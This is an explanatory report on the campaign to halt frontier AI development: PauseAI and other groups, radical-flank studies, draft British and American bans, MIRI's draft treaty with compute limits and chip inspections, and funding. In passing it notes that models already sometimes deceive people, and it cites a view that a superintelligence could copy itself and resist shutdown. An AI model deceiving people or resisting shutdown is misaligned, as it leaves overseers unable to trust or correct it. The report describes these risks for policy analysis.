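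In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that he would stop releasing new frontier models if other companies agreed to stop too. Hassabis said something close to that in Davos the following January, though nobody has shown that the strike influenced him. At PauseAI's London march in February, protesters used his words to press the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same (PauseAI (2026)).

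PauseAI uses protests to show that many ordinary people are worried, whereas a hunger strike, though legal, depends on a few people who are prepared to suffer. da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the American organizer Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need ordinary citizens, organizers, rebels and reformers inside institutions. They see PauseAI as the organizer and groups like ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. They think organizers lose credibility if the public takes them for rebels.

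This matters for safety as well as image. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI said in November 2025 that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and the AI companies. On April 10, 2026, a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server, but PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI called such attacks morally wrong and contrary to its aims.

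### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

Many activists believe that radicals help moderate groups by making them look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, they described a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and varied the aims and tactics of a second group. People supported the moderate group more when the second group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A second group with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not increase that support.

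Something similar may have happened in Britain. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth. The survey can't prove that the protest caused the change.

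Radical tactics can also harm a movement. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests reduce support for the people who carry them out. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that white voters near nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved towards the Republicans, who promised law and order. A movement could therefore lose support if voters don't distinguish its peaceful members from its violent ones.

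Whether Stop AI helps PauseAI therefore depends on whether the public can tell them apart. British drivers could easily distinguish Friends of the Earth, a charity some fifty years old, from the protesters sitting on the motorway. PauseAI and Stop AI are both new, have similar names and share a history, and Fortune put them in the same headline after the attack on Altman. So I expect PauseAI to gain less from a radical group than Friends of the Earth did, and to lose more if someone turns violent.

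Legal marches can influence politics too. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, compares places where it rained on April 15, 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States, with places that stayed dry. It reports that the dry places had bigger rallies and, later, stronger local groups, more Republican votes, and members of Congress who voted more conservatively. This supports PauseAI's idea that a protest is useful mainly for the organization it leaves behind. But the Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people in a single day, so the result may not hold for much smaller protests.

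### What PauseAI can point to

No independent study has measured PauseAI's effect on policy, and before Activoice it had no reliable count of how many people took part in its campaigns. It can cite a few results, which look respectable for an organization that has spent under $600,000 since it began.

The clearest sign that PauseAI's campaigning may have worked comes from Britain. PauseAI UK wrote an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, and 60 policymakers signed it. TIME's article about the letter revealed that Google had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though Google may have planned that anyway. If the letter helped, PauseAI won earlier testing by outsiders, but Google did not stop building models.

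Da Rui and Fournes credit their conference in Brussels with prompting Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Union's AI Act through the Parliament, to suggest restricting development beyond certain levels of capability. That is much closer to PauseAI's aim, but only a suggestion. PauseAI US says on its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, that most of its good effects will probably come from making moderate safety measures easier to pass.

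### Researchers in the movement

Few of PauseAI's leaders come from alignment research. Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years, partly in quantitative finance. Elmore was an evolutionary biologist and then studied wild animal welfare, as she explains in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, comes closest to being an alignment researcher. Transformer describes him as an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford, so he seems to have taken up campaigning without giving up research.

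PauseAI's leaders worry most about extinction, but a founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher, estimates that about half the people who join care much less about it than about other harms from AI. The chapter still focuses its message to politicians on extinction. PauseAI's second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with employment and moves on to extinction.

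Elmore thinks that meaningful technical safety work will begin only after a pause, when outside regulators have real power (*Thoughts on my relationship to EA*). Fournes made a more limited request of researchers after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He urged people working in AI safety to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians, because he expected public interest to last days, not months.

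## What the proposed halts would forbid and how they would be enforced

PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI can each state their demand in a sentence, but an inspector or a judge would need to know exactly which work it makes illegal. Four texts address that question, in very different levels of detail.

MIRI's governance team published a full example treaty in November 2025, although Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses that need further study. ControlAI wrote the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft has 42 clauses. The version Sobel took to Parliament defines superintelligence in nearly the same words as the draft, judging by the passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes.

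The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, The Standard reports. Neither version has become law. PauseAI's proposal is much shorter than the others and is a list of requirements for a treaty.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | British bill | American bill | PauseAI's proposal |
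|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Superintelligence, and AI that does AI research | Superintelligence; for a time, all work on large models | Training general systems on the scale of GPT-4 or above |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | The Home Secretary's inspectors | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | An international agency |
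| Violators face | Sanctions, then forcible disruption | Up to life in prison; fines of 10% of turnover | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Mostly left open |
| Ends when | Experts agree that alignment works, and other safeguards exist | Parliament repeals it | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules; the ban is permanent | Developers can prove safety and keep the systems under democratic control |

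### A limit on computing power

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, and researchers call each one a FLOP. A company can estimate the total before it starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, so governments can set a limit in advance. Scher and colleagues set three:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval first.
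- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

To get a training run approved, a company would hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate the run's total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to sign at the data center, and either could refuse. The company could use only methods on an approved list, and a technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

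By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the top limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows. People could keep using these models, since nobody can recall copies that are already public, but the third rule would stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, so the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

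The proposed treaty would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It also treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so governments would not have to prove what a developer intended.

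The American bill would set a similar limit for its pause, and the Standard reports that the House version covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such models, or release any they had held back. GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, used an estimated 2×10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover models of its size. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, it would also stop a company from retraining a covered model to correct a fault.

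The 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal covered any general system with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86%. The exam comes closer than the other two tests to measuring what worries people, but developers can only guess a score before training, and much smaller models have since reached 86%.

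### How a compute limit ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer training at the 10²⁴ limit could match after one year what took 3×10²⁴ FLOP at the start, after two years what took 9×10²⁴, and after three years what took 2.7×10²⁵, which is more than the estimated total for GPT-4. The resulting model would also be considerably better than GPT-4, because the calculation starts from 2025 methods and GPT-4 was trained with those of 2022.

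The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. A limit would last much longer at the slow end of that range than at the fast end.

| Computing needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP can do after three years, in FLOP at the starting date | Time until the limit allows what 2×10²⁵ FLOP did at the start |
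|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 5.9×10²⁴ | 5.0 years |
| Falls threefold each year | 2.7×10²⁵ | 2.7 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.5×10²⁶ | 1.8 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, alone reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

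Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year. Under the American bill, the secretary of the new department would adjust it annually, and keeping pace with a threefold gain each year would mean cutting it from 10²⁵ to about 3.7×10²³ within three years. A bipartisan bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of advanced models but would not stop anyone from training them. It is less flexible, with a threshold of 10²⁶ and a definition that only a joint resolution of Congress could change, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. At threefold a year, a tenfold difference between thresholds equals about two years of progress.

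Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

Lowering the limits helps only until training runs become too small to monitor. MIRI's treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take about two years to do 10²⁴ operations, which makes a secret run at that scale impractical. If training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could get the same result in about four weeks.

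Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient or helps people evade monitoring. They call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but think a cap on computing cannot work for long without it.

### Forbidding a system that could defeat the state

The draft British bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy or operate an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its "capabilities to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities, which ControlAI lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft contains no limit on computing.

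This definition still applies as training methods improve, because a system that can defeat the army is just as dangerous whether it took 10²³ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It also avoids the argument over how to measure intelligence, since it depends on the damage a system could do.

But a developer can't be sure that a model fits the definition without building it, and by then it may be too late. The American bill has the same difficulty, and its sponsors changed their wording within three weeks. On September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders's office, included any system that could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some would say that current models already do that. Under the bill Sanders introduced, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains to qualify, according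 to a press release published by Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

MIRI's treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would rarely need to apply that definition, because the FLOP limits would stop a developer much earlier. The two bills add warning signs, which are also meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence.

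#### Precursors in the British bill

ControlAI's draft divides the things that lead to superintelligence into three groups and treats each differently:

- **Resources.** The Home Secretary would monitor computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for.
- **Skills.** The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions against improving four abilities: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
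- **Accelerants.** The bill would ban automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research and development with little human control.

The forbidden skills would be hard to isolate, because training a model to write better software probably also makes it better at breaking into software. To address this, ControlAI's draft would require developers to identify abilities that could indirectly improve a forbidden skill. Read strictly, that requirement could stop most improvement of general-purpose models in Britain. But the draft also requires precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament that they go no further than necessary. The bill could therefore amount to a near-halt or to a set of rules about training data, depending on regulations that have not been written.

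A developer would commit an offence by building superintelligence on purpose or by recklessly ignoring the risk. If its work had materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume the risk was substantial. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

The ban on automated research is much stricter and would cover some safety research. Repeating Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, in which AI agents tested their own alignment methods, would probably be a crime in Britain unless a person approved each important stage beforehand. The draft has no exception for safety research, and it also binds the government, so the AI Security Institute would have to follow the same rule.

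ControlAI's draft rules out good intentions and voluntary safety codes as defenses for someone who deliberately tries to build superintelligence. A court deciding whether a developer was reckless would have to disregard extra precautions that only manage the danger from a superintelligence without preventing anyone from building one, such as a better way to align the finished system.

#### Precursors in the American bill

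Casar's list overlaps with the British one. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" the bill would ban include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify one's own functions. He also told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

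Deception is the hardest item to ban. Experiments at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown that models already sometimes deceive people, so a literal ban would cover models that people use every day. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how to remove deception reliably. The ban's scope would therefore depend on how much deception the department tolerated.

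### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

The three legislative texts, MIRI's treaty and the two bills, depend on governments knowing who has a lot of AI hardware or what companies do with it. MIRI's treaty describes the most complete system. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of chips larger than 16 H100s and moves it into declared sites.
2. Each country gives the technical body a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
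3. Anyone who wants to move AI chips gives at least 14 days' notice and waits for approval.
4. Inspectors visit the sites and check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones.
5. A country counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

Scher and colleagues think large data centers would be the easiest to find, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. To find smaller ones, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They accept that this is intrusive, but reject tracking only new chips, because a country could hide enough old chips to train a dangerous model even if most of the world's chips were new and supervised.

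Checking what a chip is doing is harder than finding it. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps records of the whole run. An inspector could then check whether the declared training would have produced those snapshots. Chips don't do this today, and Shavit describes technical problems that still have to be solved.

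Scher and colleagues are also cautious about chips that could report their use from a distance. These methods are at an early stage, and an owner could evade them by refusing to update the software on a chip whose location was unknown. For now, they see no alternative to inspectors with continuing physical access, other than destroying the world's AI chips. Counting hardware at known sites and checking declared training runs therefore look feasible today, but finding small hidden groups of chips is much less certain.

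The research ban would be even harder to verify, because research can happen on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and want governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had broken the ban. These measures might catch a large project, but a few people could keep working secretly for years. MIRI's limit on computing would stay useful only if the research ban, a much weaker part of the treaty, also worked.

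The British bill would leave chips where they are and rely on suppliers' records. The Home Secretary could also send inspectors into business premises to examine systems and data. The inspectors could test a company's model without letting its staff watch, so that the company couldn't prepare for the same test next time.

The American bill would require companies to submit plans before developing a covered system and get approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

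### Penalties and emergency powers

An individual who built superintelligence in Britain or deliberately took part in automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the destruction of the model, data and equipment. Anyone who obstructed an inspector could go to prison for two years. People who reported accidents could receive protection if they had taken the prescribed precautions, because the government would otherwise hear about fewer accidents.

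The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity that broke the law and threatened to contribute to superintelligence. If one of the four skills came close to a dangerous level, the minister could give the order to a company that had done nothing wrong. The order would last up to six months, and the minister could renew it after reporting to Parliament.

This clause is a wider version of the emergency power in Sobel's earlier amendment. It may be the most useful one for someone who doubts the rest, because it depends only on noticing a dangerous ability in time, not on predicting which training run will be dangerous.

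Parts of ControlAI's draft are also unfinished. For example, the clause on fines for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, and a minister would set the amounts later.

The American bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years for people who recklessly break certain provisions, and ten-year bans from the AI industry for others. Sanders's office compares the prison term with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, legal action forcing it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

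MIRI's proposed treaty has no prison terms because its members are countries, and each would pass its own criminal laws. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt its AI project by other means. Chips would be gathered in a few places partly so that governments could disable them quickly.

### When the restrictions would end

The British ban and the American ban on superintelligence would last until lawmakers repealed them. The American pause would end once the new department was ready, though advanced models would still need its approval.

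The conditions for ending the halt in MIRI's draft are much harder to meet. Scher and colleagues suggest that the world should first have a strong alignment field with years of success and general agreement on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the system carefully. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. So even a convincing solution to alignment might not end the halt, and MIRI expects it could last decades.

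The treaty's long duration makes it safer if alignment is very hard, but also makes it easy for opponents to attack. A government that signed would accept a halt with no end date. Major decisions would need both the United States and China to agree, so either could refuse to recognize that the conditions for ending the halt had been met. PauseAI's condition is shorter but just as demanding. It requires scientific consensus and proof that developers can control such systems.

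### Countries that refuse to join

A limit that covers only some countries would delay AI development only for a while. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause without worldwide enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition and bring in nearly every other country. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could not get AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. Members would promise to help stop any outside country that tried to build superintelligence, or at least not to get in the way. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join because of its disputed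 status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

They take the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as both a model and a warning. It has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but it might not survive a single failure to stop a misaligned superintelligence. A guest commentary published by the British defense think tank RUSI similarly argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.

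The treaty's last resort would be credible against a small country with one large data center, but much less so against Russia, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues believe that a worried coalition led by the two strongest AI powers could persuade or contain everyone else. That is plausible while only a few suppliers make advanced chips, but becomes less so as other countries learn to make them.

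The two bills would do less to stop development abroad, since each would be a national law. The British bill would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, though that could include a team in London that trained its model on computers abroad. It would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the danger every six months. The government would also need plans, tested just as often, for what it and the armed forces would do if someone built superintelligence elsewhere. The American bill would make international agreements official policy and use export controls to slow other countries down. The export controls could matter more, because so much of the industry depends on American technology.

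PauseAI wants large AI training runs and model releases to require approval from an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It proposes less than MIRI does for dealing with countries that refuse to join.

### Objections to the proposals

#### Waiting until the danger is clearer

Stopping in 2026 means giving up benefits from models that might be harmless. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous, so the stop has to come before someone trains it. Training takes thousands of chips, but running a finished model can take far fewer, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control AI use as well as training. Delay also gives countries time to build secret data centers. This reply is strong if dangerous models can spread easily, but weaker if developers can keep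 them secure.

#### Relying on defenses

Some people would rather strengthen defenses, as societies do with most dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, since an AI-designed disease might be much cheaper to release than to stop. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have better AI before defenders have repaired every important computer system.

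#### Letting AI solve alignment

A short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research. But before Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, Scher and colleagues argued that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help. The experiments weaken the first objection a little and the second much less.

#### Government power

Moving chips into monitored sites and tracking researchers would give governments tools that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. Their comparison assumes that someone will align the system, but their case for the treaty rests mainly on the expectation that no one will. The comparison is still a reply to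 critics who think alignment will succeed, who are the most likely to object.

#### Leaving the chips in place

Other critics might find the treaty too weak. Because it leaves the chips in place, a country could break the agreement and start a huge training run almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories might make that take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept them so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that inspections and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They admit that the plan could fail if new methods needed much less computing.

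#### Pausing at home first

Some people in the tech industry object to a compulsory American pause before there is an international agreement. Casar responded in Roll Call that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair defense of regulation, but it doesn't address the worry that a foreign competitor would carry on. The bill addresses this worry by calling for a worldwide ban, but that might take years, and the pause would start at once. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes superintelligence seriously, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

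Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by suggesting that the United States and China begin with measures to build trust and share information, then add restrictions as concern grows, as countries have often done with arms control.

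## How many people and how much money moved to campaigning

One well-known institute and a handful of individuals have moved from alignment research to campaigning, in a field of more than a thousand people. The campaigners also have much less money than the researchers, although MIRI received two large gifts in early 2026.

### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which Stephen McAleese posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, inside companies and at nonprofits, and that another 500 did other safety work, such as policy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These figures are rough because McAleese had to guess the size of many teams.

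On his numbers, technical work doubled in three years while other work grew fivefold. But most of the 500 write standards, study policy or train newcomers rather than campaign for a halt, and many of them want companies to keep developing AI under better rules.

MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI together probably employ about 50 people, roughly 5% of McAleese's total. Adding the whole staff of the Future of Life Institute would bring the share to about 8%. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, and 681 people signed up in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. That week's sign-ups exceeded McAleese's estimate for all technical safety workers, though most of the volunteers have jobs elsewhere and some will never attend a meeting.

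Staff numbers also understate the amount of technical work more each year, because companies with spare chips can now use AI agents for some alignment research. This cost about $4 an hour in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments. ControlAI still needs a person to meet a member of parliament.

AI companies can spend far more on safety than any nonprofit, but they can also withdraw that support. In 2023 OpenAI promised its new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both its leaders left.

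### MIRI spends about the same on different work

MIRI's yearly expenses ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2024, peaking in 2020, when it had its largest staff and was still mainly doing alignment research. At the end of 2025, MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year. Its median projection for 2026 was $8 million, with more than $10 million possible if it grew quickly. After inflation, $8 million is less than it spent in 2020.

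MIRI divides the 2026 figure into $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money goes to governance, so the remaining alignment work must be a small part of the budget. Staff costs come to about $5.4 million. If each person costs between $150,000 and $200,000, that pays for 27 to 36 people, including about seven in communications.

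Donors who believed in alignment research probably paid for much of MIRI's turn to campaigning. MIRI held no fundraisers between 2019 and late 2025 because it was living on large gifts it had received in 2020 and 2021, before it changed its strategy. It still had about $16 million at the end of 2024. At that point it didn't know how many of its 2019 donors would also fund communications and policy, but it thought this work might be easier to fund than alignment research because the case for it is simpler and less technical.

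MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, 57% of its $6 million target. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, added $1.6 million in matching money. Despite the shortfall, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls it the institute's largest fundraiser ever. Returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, or about $1.1 million, so some earlier supporters kept giving after MIRI turned to campaigning. MIRI also notes that cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and that cryptocurrency owners had given generously in better years.

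An anonymous donor then gave MIRI $2.9 million in January 2026, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The two gifts made up 79% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in total, including the fundraiser. That total, plus the $10 million MIRI had expected to have left at the end of 2025, would cover about three years of its planned spending. Without the two gifts, MIRI would have had enough for less than two years.

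MIRI doesn't expect its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to help its finances. Producing and promoting it cost far more than the institute has earned from it.

### ControlAI's donors and PauseAI's shortage

ControlAI publishes much less about its money. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) describes a team of fewer than 15 people working on a small budget, but does not give the amount. The group's British company, Secure Future Research, files the brief accounts that Britain allows very small companies. These accounts show neither income nor donors, according to *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026). Ji is hostile to ControlAI and has since corrected the claim in the title, because ControlAI only advised on the bill. The article also quotes The Guardian and Wired, which both named Tallinn as a backer of ControlAI in September 2026 without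 giving an amount.

The Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists ControlAI under its Washington address, with donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 from February to December 2025, all from Secure Future Research. This suggests that the American organization was still small and depended on the British one, though the British company may also have paid some of its costs directly.

As a rough estimate, ControlAI's total budget is probably between $2 million and $5 million a year, and it may have grown since 2025. Fifteen people at $150,000 each would cost about $2.3 million. ControlAI says people have seen its material about 200 million times. Paying for every view at a typical YouTube advertising price of $9 per thousand would add $1.8 million, but not every view was paid for.

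PauseAI has much less money, having spent under $600,000 since 2023, an average of less than $200,000 a year. That excludes PauseAI US, which raises its own money. Miller puts the cost of PauseAI UK's staff and activities at about £100,000 a year. For comparison, ControlAI cites an Anthropic advertisement for one marketing job that pays between $255,000 and $320,000.

PauseAI's international organization is a Dutch charity with an unpaid board. Its *Legal Information* says that it raises money through donations, grants and a merchandise store. The organization paid all of PauseAI UK's costs at first, but could promise to do so only until the middle of 2026. PauseAI itself expected to run out of money in October 2026, but was still organizing that month.

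### Research groups raise more

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. This is probably more than MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI combined spent that year, although the commitments may cover several years. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The increase would be about as large as ControlAI's whole staff in 2025.

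Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund, was one of FAR.AI's main supporters. The AI Safety Fund, which is funded through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, also supported it. FAR.AI thinks that having several funders protects its independence. A research group can accept money from AI companies fairly comfortably, but it would be hard to ask for that money while campaigning for governments to shut down the companies' main projects.

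Research that isn't about alignment can also attract large grants. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI and does not lobby, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. The foundation has given it at least $47 million since 2022. The October grant is more than twice what Moskovitz gave MIRI.

### Why large donors avoided campaigns for a pause

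Before MIRI turned to campaigning, Open Philanthropy funded its research, including with a $7.7 million grant in 2020. The foundation was also willing to fund people who talked publicly about extinction. The Dossier, a newsletter that attacks AI safety groups, reports that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Open Philanthropy. The center published the 2023 statement on extinction, which does not call for a pause.

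Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause if it were up to him. He was much less sure about a partial pause, which some companies or countries would ignore. He preferred responsible scaling policies as a compromise that people with different views could support. That same month, ControlAI began its first campaign, which opposed these policies.

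Karnofsky's essay gave his personal view and doesn't explain every grant the foundation made or refused. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work at the company. But his argument doesn't depend on these ties. A donor who thinks a global pause is very unlikely and a partial one may backfire has a good reason to fund research instead.

The law also makes research easier to fund than campaigning. American private foundations pay a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying, and gifts to ControlAI aren't tax-deductible in Britain or the United States. ControlAI isn't set up to accept small donations and asks individuals to get in touch only if they are considering giving $100,000 or more. It therefore relies on wealthy donors to pay its staff, while ordinary supporters help by writing to politicians.

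Funding also influences which work people choose. A researcher leaving a company can apply for a job at FAR.AI or for a grant. If she would rather campaign for a halt, there are only a few dozen paid jobs, and her employer may have money for only a few months. Many people probably never consider whether campaigning would do more good, because they can't afford to do it.

#### What changed in 2026

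Moskovitz's $10 million gift is the clearest sign that a major donor has become more willing to fund campaigning. MIRI thanks him but doesn't give his reasons. He gave the money personally, so the gift doesn't show that Coefficient Giving has changed its policy. The foundation still spends heavily on research, as its grant to Epoch AI shows.

Tallinn has funded both alignment research and campaigning for years. He has given about $170 million to AI safety by his own published list, according to *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, the Estonian broadcaster ERR's summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. Ji cites a database that covers $38 million of his donations, including $4 million to the Alignment Research Center and about $1.5 million to MIRI.

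Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz took part. ERR News, citing the *WSJ*, reports that Tallinn thinks a less careful investor would have taken his place, and that he uses his returns to support safety nonprofits. He could make billions more when Anthropic goes public. Anthropic, which campaigners want to stop, may therefore become the campaign's largest source of money. Even Pull the Plug, the London protest group, has an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to its organizers.

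ControlAI told donors in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026) that with more money it would spend about $16 million on advertising, fund 18 people to brief members of the US Congress, and have teams in every G7 country as large as its British one. It thinks $50 million a year would give it roughly a 10% chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a few years, and $500 million a year about 30%. ControlAI acknowledges in a footnote that these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling, and one reader thought they were far too high.

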